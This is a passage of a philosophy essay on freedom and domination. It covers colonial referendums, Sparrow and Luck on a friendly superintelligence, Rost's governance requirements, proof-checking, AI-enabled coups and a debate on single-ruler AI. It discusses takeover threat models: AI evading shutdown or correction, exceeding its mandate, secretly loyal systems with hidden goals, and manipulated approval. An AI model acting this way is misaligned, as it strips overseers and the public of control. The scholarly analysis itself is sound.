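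Ferreira and colleagues also replaced the agent with a computer program for some participants. This made little difference in France, where principals still valued control at about 37 points, or roughly 90 euro cents. In Japan the figure was about 41 points, higher than with a human agent. The researchers concluded that people wanted to carry out their own decisions, and found no sign that they were paying to avoid another person's decisions. An earlier experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel, with a different design, did find that people wanted independence from others, so the question is still open.

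If Ferreira and colleagues are right, their result gives republicans little support. The slaves of a kindly master already carry out their own decisions, so they would have what these participants were paying for. The experiment also compares making a decision with letting someone else make it. Nobody has tested whether participants would pay to remove a power that someone holds over them but never uses.

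### Territories that voted to stay

Some peoples have voted to stay under a stronger country's rule. In 1995, about 74 per cent of voters in Bermuda, a British territory, rejected independence. The main pro-independence party had urged its supporters not to vote, and turnout was about 59 per cent.

The votes in Tokelau are weaker evidence of a wish to stay. New Zealand administers Tokelau, a group of three atolls with about 1,500 people. In 2006 and 2007, Tokelau voted on governing itself in free association with New Zealand, which would have kept close ties between them. About 60 per cent were in favour the first time and 64 per cent the second, but the rules required two-thirds. The second vote fell 16 votes short, so Tokelau kept its status although most voters wanted to change it.

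New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, voted against independence three times. The share voting against was 56.7 per cent in 2018 and 53.3 per cent in 2020, then jumped to 96.5 per cent in 2021, though hardly anyone had changed their mind. Pro-independence parties, which get most of their support from the indigenous Kanak people, had asked France to postpone the last vote because Covid-19 had killed many Kanaks and their families were in mourning. France refused, the parties called a boycott, and turnout fell from about 86 to 44 per cent.

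Even Bermuda's vote against independence is hard to read as support for being in a stronger party's power, because Bermudians already ran most of their own affairs and could vote on independence again later. Like the Genoese who hired their podestà, they had kept some control over how they were governed. New Caledonians might also have lost their French subsidies and passports with independence, and someone could vote to keep those even if they disliked being governed from Paris. These territories also aren't typical of former colonies, because most of the colonies that wanted to leave had already left.

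In 1958 France offered its African colonies a choice between membership of a new French-led community and immediate independence without French help. About 95 per cent of Guinean voters chose independence, and France quickly withdrew its officials and aid. Guinea's first president, Sékou Touré, then ruled as a dictator until he died in 1984. Guineans clearly wanted self-rule enough to make sacrifices for it, but their vote doesn't show whether self-rule made their lives better.

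The votes and experiments can't settle what is valuable, because people can want things that are bad for them and not want things that are good. If people can learn to like having a governor by living under one, they can also learn to like being in charge by growing up in a society that praises self-reliance.

A vote can still give a ruler permission to stay, which a survey can't. Most Bermudian voters gave Britain that permission, even if they were wrong about what was good for them. It is less clear what this means for the quarter who voted to leave, or for a people that colonisation has made a minority. Kanaks are only about two-fifths of New Caledonia's population, largely because France settled other people there. Only residents with long-standing ties to the territory could vote in New Caledonia's independence referendums, and when France tried in 2024 to let more recent arrivals vote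 in local elections, deadly riots broke out.

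## Rule by a friendly superintelligence

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, as saying that once computers took control, people would survive only as long as the machines allowed it, and that "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Many researchers have since tried to work out how to build a superintelligence that would care about us. Some people would be happy to live under one. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, said in 2015 that we would want to be "the family pet".

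Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even a friendly superintelligence would be a disaster. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, disagrees but explains why the question matters by comparing building a superintelligence to boarding a plane. Most of us fly even though planes sometimes crash, because we will probably arrive safely. But if the best we could hope for was that hijackers would hold us for a few days and then let us go, we would stay at home whatever the odds of a crash.

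### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow assumes that a superintelligence is possible and uses Pettit's definition of domination. His argument has five steps:

1. People are unfree if another party can interfere in their choices at will, even if it never does.
2. A superintelligence would be able to interfere in people's choices.
3. It could use its intelligence to defeat any attempt to limit its power, so people couldn't stop it.
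4. Making it friendly would change what it wanted to do, but not what it could do.
5. So even a friendly superintelligence would be our master, and we would be unfree.

He concludes that if AI research might really lead to superintelligence, we should think about stopping the research instead of trying to make the result friendly.

The first step is the republican view, which anyone who thinks that only likely interference reduces freedom will reject. Sparrow suspects that this rival idea of freedom is popular in AI research partly because technology companies and their founders fund much of the work and would rather not hear that their power makes others less free. He may be right about some researchers, but Carter and Kramer defend the same idea for reasons unrelated to AI.

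Sparrow takes the third step from the literature on superintelligence, which he says treats it as "an article of faith". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) defend it in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, arguing that a superintelligence could spread copies of itself through the internet or persuade people not to switch it off. They compare humans trying to control it to small children trying to control an adult. But Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that showing that AI systems could gain vast power doesn't show that humans would lose theirs. For Sparrow's argument to work, a superintelligence must be stronger than everything people could use against it, including other AI systems. That is plausible if one system is far ahead of all the others, but less so if many systems have similar abilities.

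The comparison with pets makes the argument seem stronger than it is. A cat's owner chooses its food, shuts it in at night and has it neutered, so being a pet sounds bad even to someone who doesn't mind unused power. Sparrow says that a pet with the run of the house is still a slave, but an owner who never interferes is as hard to imagine as a slaveholder who never does. A superintelligence that left us entirely alone would be more like Kramer's gentle giant after she moved back to the village. One that governed us would make decisions that people now make for themselves, so we could object to its rule on the same grounds as a colonised people, even if we didn't mind its unused power.

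### Three ways out

Sparrow considers three ways a friendly superintelligence might avoid being our master. The first is that it might interfere only when doing so is in our interests. Suppose it closes a dangerous mountain road for reasons most drivers would accept. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that power used in our interests is compatible with our freedom only if we could resist it. Drivers in a democracy can challenge such a closure in court or vote against the government that ordered it. Under the superintelligence, they can complain, but the road will reopen only if the superintelligence agrees with them.

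A superintelligence might instead ask us what we want and carry out our decisions, as a civil service is supposed to. Sparrow thinks this idea has some merit, because AI can clearly be a useful tool for achieving our own goals. But he holds that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". A government has to justify itself in terms that citizens accept, and they have to be able to stop it if they aren't convinced, in the last resort by overthrowing it. A superintelligence that consulted us might give excellent justifications, but we couldn't stop it if we rejected them.

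The hardest case for Sparrow is a superintelligence whose makers have guaranteed that it will never want to harm us. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he still thinks we would be unfree, because the superintelligence could harm us if it wanted to. We would be free only if it were *unable* to act against our interests, presumably because its design prevented it from wanting to. Sparrow doubts that we could impose such a limit, or that something so limited would be a genuine agent. He also warns that its fixed idea of our interests might turn out to differ from our own.

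The doubt about the machine's agency is not convincing. Luck points out that you probably can't genuinely want to torture a child for fun, and you are still an agent. And if Sparrow were right that the machine isn't an agent, we would be living near something very powerful, as people live near a volcano, but it wouldn't dominate us, because only agents can dominate.

A better reason to think this way out fails is that a superintelligence might be unable to want to harm us but still overrule us whenever it thought that was good for us, as it did with the mountain road. To make us free in Pettit's sense, its makers would have to make it unable to overrule us, and then it would no longer be ruling. So Sparrow seems right that no degree of friendliness is enough for republican freedom. But the more certain the friendliness, the less his conclusion rests on the risk of something going wrong, and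 the more it depends on the disputed first step. No one knows how to make an AI system's friendliness certain, though, and value drift would be a reason to worry about its power even if the first step is wrong.

### Should we want God not to exist?

Luck thinks Sparrow's argument also applies to God. God, if there is one, can interfere in our choices, and we can't prevent this. So if we should want nothing to dominate us, we should want God not to exist. Luck thinks that people who would like there to be a God, whether or not they believe in one, have to reject one of Sparrow's premises.

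Sparrow's answers to the three ways out apply to God as well. A good God would still be a benevolent dictator. God might consider our wishes before sending a flood, but we couldn't remove God from power if we disagreed. Believers don't usually think that a perfectly good God is any less of an agent for being unable to have evil desires. We would also fail Pettit's eyeball test with God, as Sparrow thinks we would with a superintelligence. Luck notes that Pettit himself once wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could keep a republican state going, but accepts that this may have been a figure of speech.

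Republicans could agree that God would dominate us. Some people hope, for roughly this reason, that there is no God. The journalist Christopher Hitchens, for example, compared God to a dictator whose rule continues after you die. Luck's other example may be harder for republicans. Suppose a distant alien civilisation is so advanced that it could interfere with us whenever it liked, but so wise and kind that it would do so only if that was right. It would be odd to hope that no such civilisation exists.

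A superintelligence also differs from God in two ways. Luck borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's account, on which God's goodness follows from God's other qualities. An all-knowing and perfectly free God knows which action is best and has no irrational impulses that could prevent it. We can't infer a superintelligence's goodness from its intelligence so easily. Rendall and colleagues point out that philosophers disagree about whether highly intelligent minds would all reach the same moral insights, and that a superintelligence that did reach them might not act on them. Somebody would also have chosen to build the superintelligence, probably without asking most of the people it would rule. Those people would have a complaint against its makers that nobody has in God's case.

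These differences give us more reason to fear a superintelligence than to fear God, but they don't explain why only the superintelligence's power would make us unfree. Luck's comparison therefore shows that many people would accept being in a much stronger party's power if that party were good enough, but not that they would lose nothing by it. Someone might want God to exist because God would offer justice and eternal life, and accept the loss of independence in exchange.

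### Two futures

Luck describes two futures to show that domination can be good overall. In the first, people build a friendly superintelligence that can't act against their interests. It helps them develop technologies that transform them, but despite its efforts they become decadent and fearful. To protect their luxury, they attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to having one, and eventually they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second future, the superintelligence can act against people's interests. Events unfold in the same way until people plan the attacks, and then the superintelligence stops them.

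The second future is clearly better. Luck concludes that we should want to be optimally free rather than maximally free, meaning as free as we can be while something could still overrule us when that was right. Overruling us would rarely be right. He thinks it would be wrong to stop a parent from scolding a child slightly too harshly, but right to stop one from burning the child with a cigarette. He also cites Gheaus's argument that children are better off if their parents keep some uncontrolled power over them.

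This outweighs the harm that Sparrow describes, but doesn't show that there is no harm. Luck himself says that we have to weigh the good an intervention does against the harm to our freedom, which assumes that there is such a harm. But he also claims that if a friendly superintelligence of the right kind would be bad, the loss of freedom wouldn't be the reason. That doesn't follow, because losing freedom can be bad even when the benefits outweigh the loss.

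We also can't use the two futures to judge how large the harm is, because the lives of everyone else in the galaxy depend on which one we get. To isolate the harm, we would have to suppose that people never plan anything terrible, so that the superintelligence never has a reason to overrule them. It would then be like the kindly master, and Luck's example doesn't help us decide whether unused power like his matters.

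Republicans could even prefer Luck's second future, because in the first one humanity has uncontrolled power over every other species. But they would add that preventing a war doesn't require power over everything else people do. The police can arrest the parent with the cigarette without having the power to decide what the rest of us read or whom we marry, and courts can check the police. Luck can reply that human courts would be no use if all of humanity wanted the war. That justifies giving the superintelligence a power humans can't remove, but only to stop the war, not to run their lives in general.

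It also isn't clear what "as free as possible" would mean under such a ruler. If freedom is the absence of interference, a superintelligence that intervenes once a century leaves people almost completely free. But under Pettit's definition, which Luck uses, the superintelligence could make people freer only by giving up some of its power, for example by putting everything except weapons beyond its own reach.

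A morally better ruler might also intervene more often than Luck's examples suggest. The philosophers Price and Vold expect machines with higher ethical standards than ours to discourage some things we take for granted, such as favouring our own group over strangers. They accept that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, as it was when countries banned slavery and child labour. But they ask whether we want to live in "a well-curated moral zoo", even if its fences are so good that we never notice them. Luck thinks a superintelligence could judge much more precisely than we can where interference stops being justified. That may be true, but we would then find it hard to tell whether it had set the right limits on us.

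Sparrow and Luck disagree less than they first seem to. Both think that a friendly superintelligence would make us less free. Sparrow accepts that we might sometimes have good reason to become its pets, although the benefits would have to be "spectacular indeed". But he doesn't compare the loss of freedom with benefits such as cures for most diseases, which he would need to do to show that we should stop the research. Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

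### Can we be governed by something we can't understand?

Even if a superintelligence let us overrule it, we might not know when to. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always tacitly assumed that rulers and subjects have roughly comparable minds. A finance minister may know far more about tax than you do, but you could follow the minister's reasons with enough time and help.

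Rost considers a case as favourable to the superintelligence as he can make it. The superintelligence tries to do its job and has authority over only one area, such as checking whether countries are keeping to a treaty. Elected governments decide everything else. The constitution lets them suspend or dissolve it, and they must renew its mandate regularly. Rost then asks whether the superintelligence could meet six requirements that we normally place on powerful unelected institutions.

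| Requirement | What it asks | The problem with a superintelligence | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Its reasoning may be beyond any human mind | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can anyone make it justify itself and penalise it for failing? | Its overseers may be unable to evaluate what it tells them | Depends on technical progress |
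| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | It has to accept limits that it could escape | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people contest its decisions effectively? | A legal right to overrule it is little use without the practical ability | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't handle? | It would do nearly everything better, so its role would keep growing | Fails, but better design might help |
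| Resilience | Could government carry on if it failed? | Too much depends on a single system | Fails, but better design might help |

Subsidiarity could fail to protect elected governments even if the superintelligence didn't want more power. If it handled treaties well, parliaments might vote to give it control of trade, then banking, then public health. It might exceed its mandate in an emergency and handle it so well that everyone approved afterwards. Each step could be democratic and sensible, but together they could leave elected governments with very little to do.

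Rost suggests having several superintelligences that check one another, for resilience and non-domination. This might stop one faulty system from bringing down the whole government. It is less clear that this would make people free, because they would be in much the same position as Simpson's slave with three masters. They would be safe as long as the superintelligences didn't combine against them, but they couldn't control whether that happened.

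Rost claims that the usual checks on power would fail together under a superintelligence. Even if a central bank's reasoning is obscure, legislators can still see whether prices are rising and replace the people who run it. But understanding a superintelligence's reasons, judging its performance and contesting its decisions would all depend on people's ability to evaluate it, so losing that ability would weaken all three checks.

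He also distinguishes reasoning that we can't see from reasoning that we couldn't follow even if we saw it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime, although its maker kept its workings secret. People could have understood the program if the company had published the details. A superintelligence might show us every step of its reasoning and still leave us unable to tell whether a decision was acceptable.

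We might instead trust the superintelligence's record, as patients trust surgeons whose methods they don't understand. Rost thinks this is the most promising way to justify its authority. But to judge that record, people would need to know what would have happened without the superintelligence, and it might be able to influence the statistics they used. A good record also doesn't give anyone the right to rule. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, a 2026 essay, argues that treating a system as legitimate because it behaves well "mistakes performance for authorization". *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) argues that being better than people at detecting errors doesn't give an AI system the authority to decide which errors matter. Surgeons, too, need a patient's consent even when they are right about what the patient needs.

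Rost considers the objection that he guaranteed his own result by applying democratic standards to something he defines as beyond human understanding. He replies that his six requirements give varied results for existing institutions. This shows that the requirements can distinguish between human institutions, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. He calls a gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the stronger party well enough for the usual checks to work, so unsurprisingly the checks fail when the gap is radical. The important question is whether a real superintelligence would be that hard to evaluate. It might not be, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it.

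### A proof that people can check but can't follow

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day by the Lean and Mathlib communities, bases its certificate of correctness on four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code successfully, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, some written by outside programmers, then accepted the proof. The checkers ran on an inert copy so that no malicious code in the original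 could affect the result.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that his own checks had succeeded by 21 November. He is also writing a guide for human readers with help from several AI models. The 22 November version was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove outright. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

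So people can sometimes check the work of a system whose reasoning they can't yet follow. *Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, proposes making powerful AI safe in a similar way. An AI system would have to prove that it obeyed certain rules, and people would need to understand only the rules and the program that checked the proof. If this worked for government, the gap in ability that Rost describes would matter much less.

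### Why a government can't prove that it is right

Suppose a superintelligence replaces the water manager in the dry valley and decides when each farmer may irrigate. It could prove that its plan never uses more water than the reservoir holds, but it would have much more trouble proving that the plan is good.

Mathematicians agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis was without having a proof of it. The farmers don't agree on what it means to share water fairly. Some want equal shares, some want more for the thirstiest crops, and the oldest families think they should come first. Better mathematics wouldn't settle this, because they want different things. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that we don't yet know how to specify even "Don't harm humans" formally, though they think proofs can still do a lot for safety where the rules are easier to state. Precise rules can also be wrong. *Zero-Trust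 Formal Methods* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents built software for checking other programs' answers, and reviewers found defects in the specifications, including some in published standards.

The plan also depends on facts that nobody can prove, such as how much rain will fall and what the farmers will plant. A proof could show that the plan follows from the forecasts, but not that the forecasts are right. Waiting for the harvest would help, but the farmers still couldn't see what a different plan would have produced. Some factual claims are easier to check. If a superintelligence monitoring a treaty says that a country has hidden missiles in a particular tunnel, inspectors can go and look, but they may have to take its word for it if it says that there are no hidden missiles anywhere.

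Most farmers would read a summary of the plan, not the proof, and the two might not match. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The paper shows that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written proof people were reading. A superintelligence could likewise prove one thing about the water and reassure the farmers about another, even without meaning to deceive them.

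Even a perfect check wouldn't give them an explanation. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that ordinary proofs contain ideas that people can grasp and share, whereas a computer can check a formal proof that nobody understands. Suppose a checker could certify that the water plan was the fairest possible, even though it would kill one farmer's orchard. He would know the decision was right, but nobody could tell him why. Many people would think he was still owed a reason. Someone who cares only about welfare could reply that we want reasons mainly because they help us find mistakes, and that here there are none to find. That probably explains much of our reaction, but perhaps not all of it, because a reason would also help the farmer see the decision as more than an order.

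The farmers' larger problem is that checking a decision doesn't give them control over it. If Alpöge's proof had been wrong, mathematicians could have rejected it, and Claude couldn't have forced them to accept it. But farmers who find a mistake in the water plan also need the power to stop the pumps. Proof-checking therefore answers Rost's worry that we couldn't judge a superintelligence better than it answers Sparrow's worry that we couldn't stop one.

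Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal could give the farmers some control as well, because it includes computers that run a program only if there is a proof that it follows the rules. Suppose these computers control the pumps, and the farmers write a rule that every farm must get a minimum amount of water. If the superintelligence couldn't get around the computers, this would be an external check of the kind Pettit wants, and the farmers would be freer.

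But the check would cover only what the farmers could state precisely. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that we know how to formally verify almost none of the outputs we might want from a powerful AI. The superintelligence would decide everything else, including how to share the water above the minimum. If the valley became so complicated that the farmers asked it to write the rules too, they would again have to trust it, unless they could still judge whether the rules were what they wanted.

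## A few people in command of obedient AI

Kramer's gentle giant could subjugate a village without anyone's help. Human rulers, even absolute monarchs, have always relied on other people to grow food, pay taxes, keep records and carry weapons, and those people can sometimes refuse. If obedient AI could do all of this, an ordinary person could have the giant's power without necessarily being as gentle.

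### What rulers have needed from their subjects

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states serve their citizens largely because they depend on them. People influence governments by voting and protesting, but also by being useful. A government funded by taxes from skilled workers has a reason to educate them, and one that needs a large and willing army has a reason to extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being useful may matter even more than voting, and that we overlook it because no state has ever managed without its people.

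Oil states are a partial test. A government that gets most of its money from oil needs little tax from its citizens, who tend to be less involved in politics. It can also use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. If AI companies came to produce most of a country's wealth, its government might end up in a similar position. Norway is an encouraging exception. It was already a rich democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has stayed one. But Norway still taxes its workers heavily and needs them to run its hospitals and defend its borders, so we can learn little from it about a government that didn't need its people.

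Soldiers and officials also have some discretion. A clerk can deliberately lose a file, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI that reliably did what the ruler intended would do neither. Citizens could lose this protection without anyone planning a dictatorship. Elections could continue, crime could fall and public services could improve, while politicians increasingly relied on AI to draft and enforce the laws. Citizens might be better off than ever and still have little left to bargain with if the government stopped listening to them.

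Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in scenarios like this, each change makes the next one easier and meets little resistance. But people react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, so they might strike, vote or organise against AI while governments still needed them. This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose their influence slowly and without resisting. It is less reassuring if the change is quick or secret. Expectations can also make things worse. Jedlička gives the example of a financially sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will. Similarly, politicians or companies might try to seize power through AI mainly because they expected their rivals to.

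### Seizing power without followers

Large projects have usually needed many willing people. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. Anyone running a project that size has to convince its staff that the work is good, or at least acceptable.

Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, but they succeeded only because the rest of the army didn't stop them. The political scientist Naunihal Singh describes coups as coordination games, much like the game Ingham and Lovett use to explain why a crowd of neighbours may be unable to attack anyone. Each officer would resist if the others did, so the plotters win by making everyone think that nobody else will. Plotters almost never manage this in mature democracies.

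Plotters with an obedient AI army wouldn't have to persuade anyone. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the profile, also co-wrote a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden. The profile describes several ways a small group could gain control of military AI. A government might build the systems to obey the head of state instead of the law. A company might secretly train them to be loyal to its executives, and they might pass that loyalty on to later systems they helped build. An attacker might hack many of these systems at once. Researchers have already trained AI systems with hidden goals, but only simple ones that were easy to detect, and nobody knows whether detection would keep up with more complex ones.

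### One country far ahead of the rest

Colonial powers depended on the people they ruled too. Britain governed India with an army made up mostly of Indian soldiers, and British rule couldn't continue if enough Indians stopped working for it, which was the basis of Gandhi's campaigns of non-cooperation. An occupier with obedient AI wouldn't need local clerks or local soldiers, or even soldiers of its own, whose families might want them home.

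A country might also become overwhelmingly powerful without occupying other countries, which 80,000 Hours calls "outgrowing the world". Suppose one country already produces half of the world's output, and AI lets its economy grow by 30 per cent a year while everyone else's grows by 3 per cent. After twenty years it would produce about 99 per cent of the total. This is far from inevitable, because no country now produces much more than a quarter of world output, and the leader would have to stop its technology from spreading, which usually means giving up some of the benefits of trade.

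If this country left everyone else alone, it would resemble the fleet that anchors off the island and makes no demands. On Ypi's and Renzo's accounts of colonialism, its strength alone wouldn't make it a coloniser. But other countries might run their hospitals and power stations on its AI, and it could then ruin any of them by switching the service off. Cutting off a service that people already rely on looks more like removing an option than like failing to help, which Pettit doesn't count as interference. The country could influence another's laws without ever mentioning a cutoff.

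Foreigners would have less protection than the leading country's own citizens, who might still have votes and courts. Their governments would also struggle to protect them by limiting AI at home. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states that keep people in charge of defence and economic planning may fall behind states that don't. A country could therefore have to choose between making its own citizens less necessary and becoming weaker than its neighbours.

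### A takeover that people are glad of

In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) compares a single AI project that becomes strong enough to take over the world to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*. The Ring gives its owner enough power to control the world, and several wise characters refuse to take it because they fear what it would do to them. Cotton-Barratt thinks common-sense morality might call such an AI project evil whatever its intentions, because it suddenly takes power away from every other country, organisation and person. Many of them might end up happy with the result, but he believes there would still be something illegitimate about the project.

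He doesn't settle what makes it illegitimate. It might violate people's rights, be an uncooperative way to treat them, or show bad character. But he contrasts it with persuading people to share your values and making money by selling them things, which he considers legitimate ways to gain influence. This suggests that he objects partly to how the project gets its power. Ypi's comparison with a forced marriage supports that kind of objection, since it is unacceptable to choose a woman's husband for her even if he is a good one.

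A company could avoid this objection and still become just as powerful. Suppose its AI is so good that everyone freely buys it, until the company is richer and stronger than all the world's governments together. Each sale is legitimate, but everyone ends up at the company's mercy. Cotton-Barratt's separate objection, which he credits to Pettit, is that being in an organisation's power may be bad for people even if the organisation is benevolent, as it is for a slave with a kind master.

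His remaining objection is that power is likely to be abused. People behave well partly because others reward them for it, and over time this pressure changes what they want. Someone with enough power no longer feels the pressure and may stop hearing criticism. This could be a serious danger, but it would be no reason to object to a ruler who was certain to stay good.

Suppose a woman called Vera commands AI that does whatever she intends, and no one can stop her. She gives everyone a generous income, lets them live as they like, and will certainly never change. People who care only about welfare would have no objection. 80,000 Hours recognises in a note that if political power matters only for its effects, people no longer need it under a benevolent dictator who can permanently guarantee their welfare.

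The other views still count against Vera. Republicans would say that she dominates everyone. Kolodny could say that she has made everyone her inferior, since her power is lasting, covers everything and can't be escaped. If she replaced elected governments, their citizens would also have lost the chance to make decisions together, which Renzo thinks they have an interest in doing. If Kolodny is right that only people can outrank people, we have one more reason to object to Vera than to an equally kind and reliable superintelligence. How much this matters in practice depends on which one we could more safely trust.

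### Does secure power make people better?

In August 2026, cousin_it and Seth Herd published their debate about what would happen if powerful AI obeyed one or a few people, after privately exchanging and revising drafts for about ten rounds. Both would prefer that nobody built such AI, but Herd thinks having a single ruler would probably turn out well, while cousin_it thinks it would probably be a disaster.

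Herd thinks greed and incompetence explain far more of the harm rulers have done than cruelty does. Russian landowners, for example, exploited their serfs mainly because freeing them would have been expensive, and rarely because they enjoyed cruelty. Herd says he learned about the period by asking AI models. A Soviet official in Ryazan promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that production collapsed in later years. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence could avoid such mistakes, and could make everyone rich at almost no cost to themselves.

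Herd thinks most people wish others more good than harm, so someone in this position would usually be kind. He also expects decades of safety, honest advice and reflection to make them a better person, and concludes that secure power "purifies". He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome from a single ruler at 90 to 99 per cent, and the chance that the ruler is a truly horrible person, with truly horrible results, at 1 to 10 per cent. He calls this risk low but says he is very uncertain about the figure.

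According to cousin_it, a ruler who could easily be generous would still have no particular reason to be generous to us. The ruler could create new creatures they liked better, or keep the people they liked and discard the rest. Even a well-meaning ruler might impose an ideology, for example by trying to "cure" gay people. Good advice might not help either, because rulers prefer advisers who agree with them. As evidence, cousin_it cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict how the government used it.

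Herd replies that a superintelligence would probably flatter its ruler only on request, and that the ruler would remember making the request. That doesn't seem like much of an obstacle, because people often choose agreeable company without thinking of it as self-deception, and a ruler could ask for a "supportive" adviser in the same way.

Commenters on the debate raised further problems. One asked readers to imagine the ruler as a three-year-old who gets every wish and faces only the difficulties they ask for. We wouldn't expect the child to grow into a good adult, and an adult in the same position might not do much better. Another pointed out that many people who are already safe and comfortable still worry constantly about what others think of them. A ruler with no enemies might want admiration just as badly.

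The commenter with the three-year-old also questioned whether giving the ruler more time supports Herd's view. Suppose that each day there is a small chance *a* that the ruler asks for something that leads to wisdom and lasting kindness, and a small chance *b* that they ask for something that permanently prevents this, such as a change to their own mind that removes all self-doubt. The chance that the good request comes first is about *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* and *b* are both one in a thousand, that chance is a half, and giving the ruler more centuries to reflect doesn't improve it. To reach Herd's 90 per cent this way, the good request would have to be nine times as likely as the bad one, and to reach 99 per cent, 99 times as likely.

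Herd could answer that *b* is tiny, because people rarely commit to never changing their minds. That may be true, but nobody has ever had a reliable way to do it. He could still be right to be optimistic about many people. But the percentages are guesses about a situation no one has been in, as he more or less admits, and they seem much too confident.

### What Herd counts as good

Even if Herd's percentages were right, they wouldn't measure how bad it is to be in someone's power. He judges a future mainly by whether the people living in it and thoughtful people alive today approve of it, so domination counts against a future only to the extent that somebody disapproves of it. In the comments, Herd doubts that losing a say in government would make people's lives worse, since they have little say in a democracy anyway. That is roughly true of one voter among millions, but voters together can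 remove a government, which they couldn't do under Vera.

Approval is also a risky measure when the ruler may be able to manufacture it. Herd told the commenter who worried about admiration that a ruler could have the AI make everyone think highly of them, and that this needn't be very harmful in itself. He says elsewhere that directly controlling people's thoughts seems evil, so he presumably doesn't want this to happen. If it did, the subjects would approve sincerely, unlike Colonel Lloyd's slaves, who said they were contented because they were afraid. But we still couldn't tell from the subjects' approval whether they were living well.

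The approval of people alive today avoids this problem, because no future ruler can tamper with it. But then we have to decide whether to approve of a world of contented subjects who could never overrule their ruler. This is the question about the kindly master again, and we can't answer it with Herd's forecast of how well the master will behave.

### Would it be safer to spread the AI out?

Herd accepts the risks of a single ruler mainly because he thinks it would be worse to give everyone AI that could invent weapons and build better AI. He compares such AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear bomb. If one person in a million would use it to kill as many people as possible, a billion users would include a thousand such people. They would need only one kind of weapon that nobody could defend against. If there are ten possible kinds, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of having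 a good defence, the chance that all ten have one is only about 60 per cent. Preventing attacks might then require watching everybody, which would give the watchers the kind of power that spreading AI was supposed to prevent.

Against this, cousin_it argues that the defenders would have AI too. If someone made a virus in a basement, somebody else's AI could find a cure, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. Bigger weapons would be easier to detect. cousin_it expects ordinary people to use AI mostly to look after themselves and to resist those in power. When a commenter objected that cousin_it was betting on every weapon having a defence, cousin_it admitted that some might not, but thought the danger from rulers was much more certain.

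They also disagree about abundance. Herd thinks AI would create so much wealth that even 1 per cent of it would make everyone richer than people have ever been. But cousin_it thinks rivals can spend any amount of wealth on competing with each other, and that those who spend less on ordinary people will win. If cousin_it is right, a few competing rulers could be worse than one. Herd prefers a single ruler partly because he agrees that competition is dangerous. The case for spreading AI out therefore depends on giving enough people enough power to restrain the strongest, because dividing control among a handful of rivals might make all of them more ruthless.

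The disagreement is narrower for the near future. Herd thinks wide access to AI that can't yet threaten everyone could well make the world safer, and cousin_it would like ordinary people to keep such AI. Neither can say exactly when AI would become too dangerous to share.

### Power that companies already have

Some writers think AI companies already dominate people. Hamilton gives the example of a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window, in case adverts on a shared device spoil the surprise. Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters his master to avoid punishment. The comparison is weak, because the man can avoid the problem with one click and nobody has any interest in spoiling his proposal.

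Hamilton's political examples are stronger. Myanmar's military used Facebook to stir up hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and the company's executives had to decide which posts to allow. The Rohingya and others in Myanmar who disagreed with the military had no control over that decision. Leaving Facebook wouldn't have protected the Rohingya, because their neighbours would still have seen the posts. As under colonial rule, people in another country made decisions that greatly affected Myanmar's politics.

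What happened in Myanmar did terrible harm, so we can object to it without the republican view. That view differs from Carter and Kramer's over power that companies could use but don't. Hamilton accepts that recent research has eased some fears about social media feeds radicalising people, but argues that users are unfree anyway because the companies are able to influence them. Carter and Kramer would ask how likely the companies are to use that ability.

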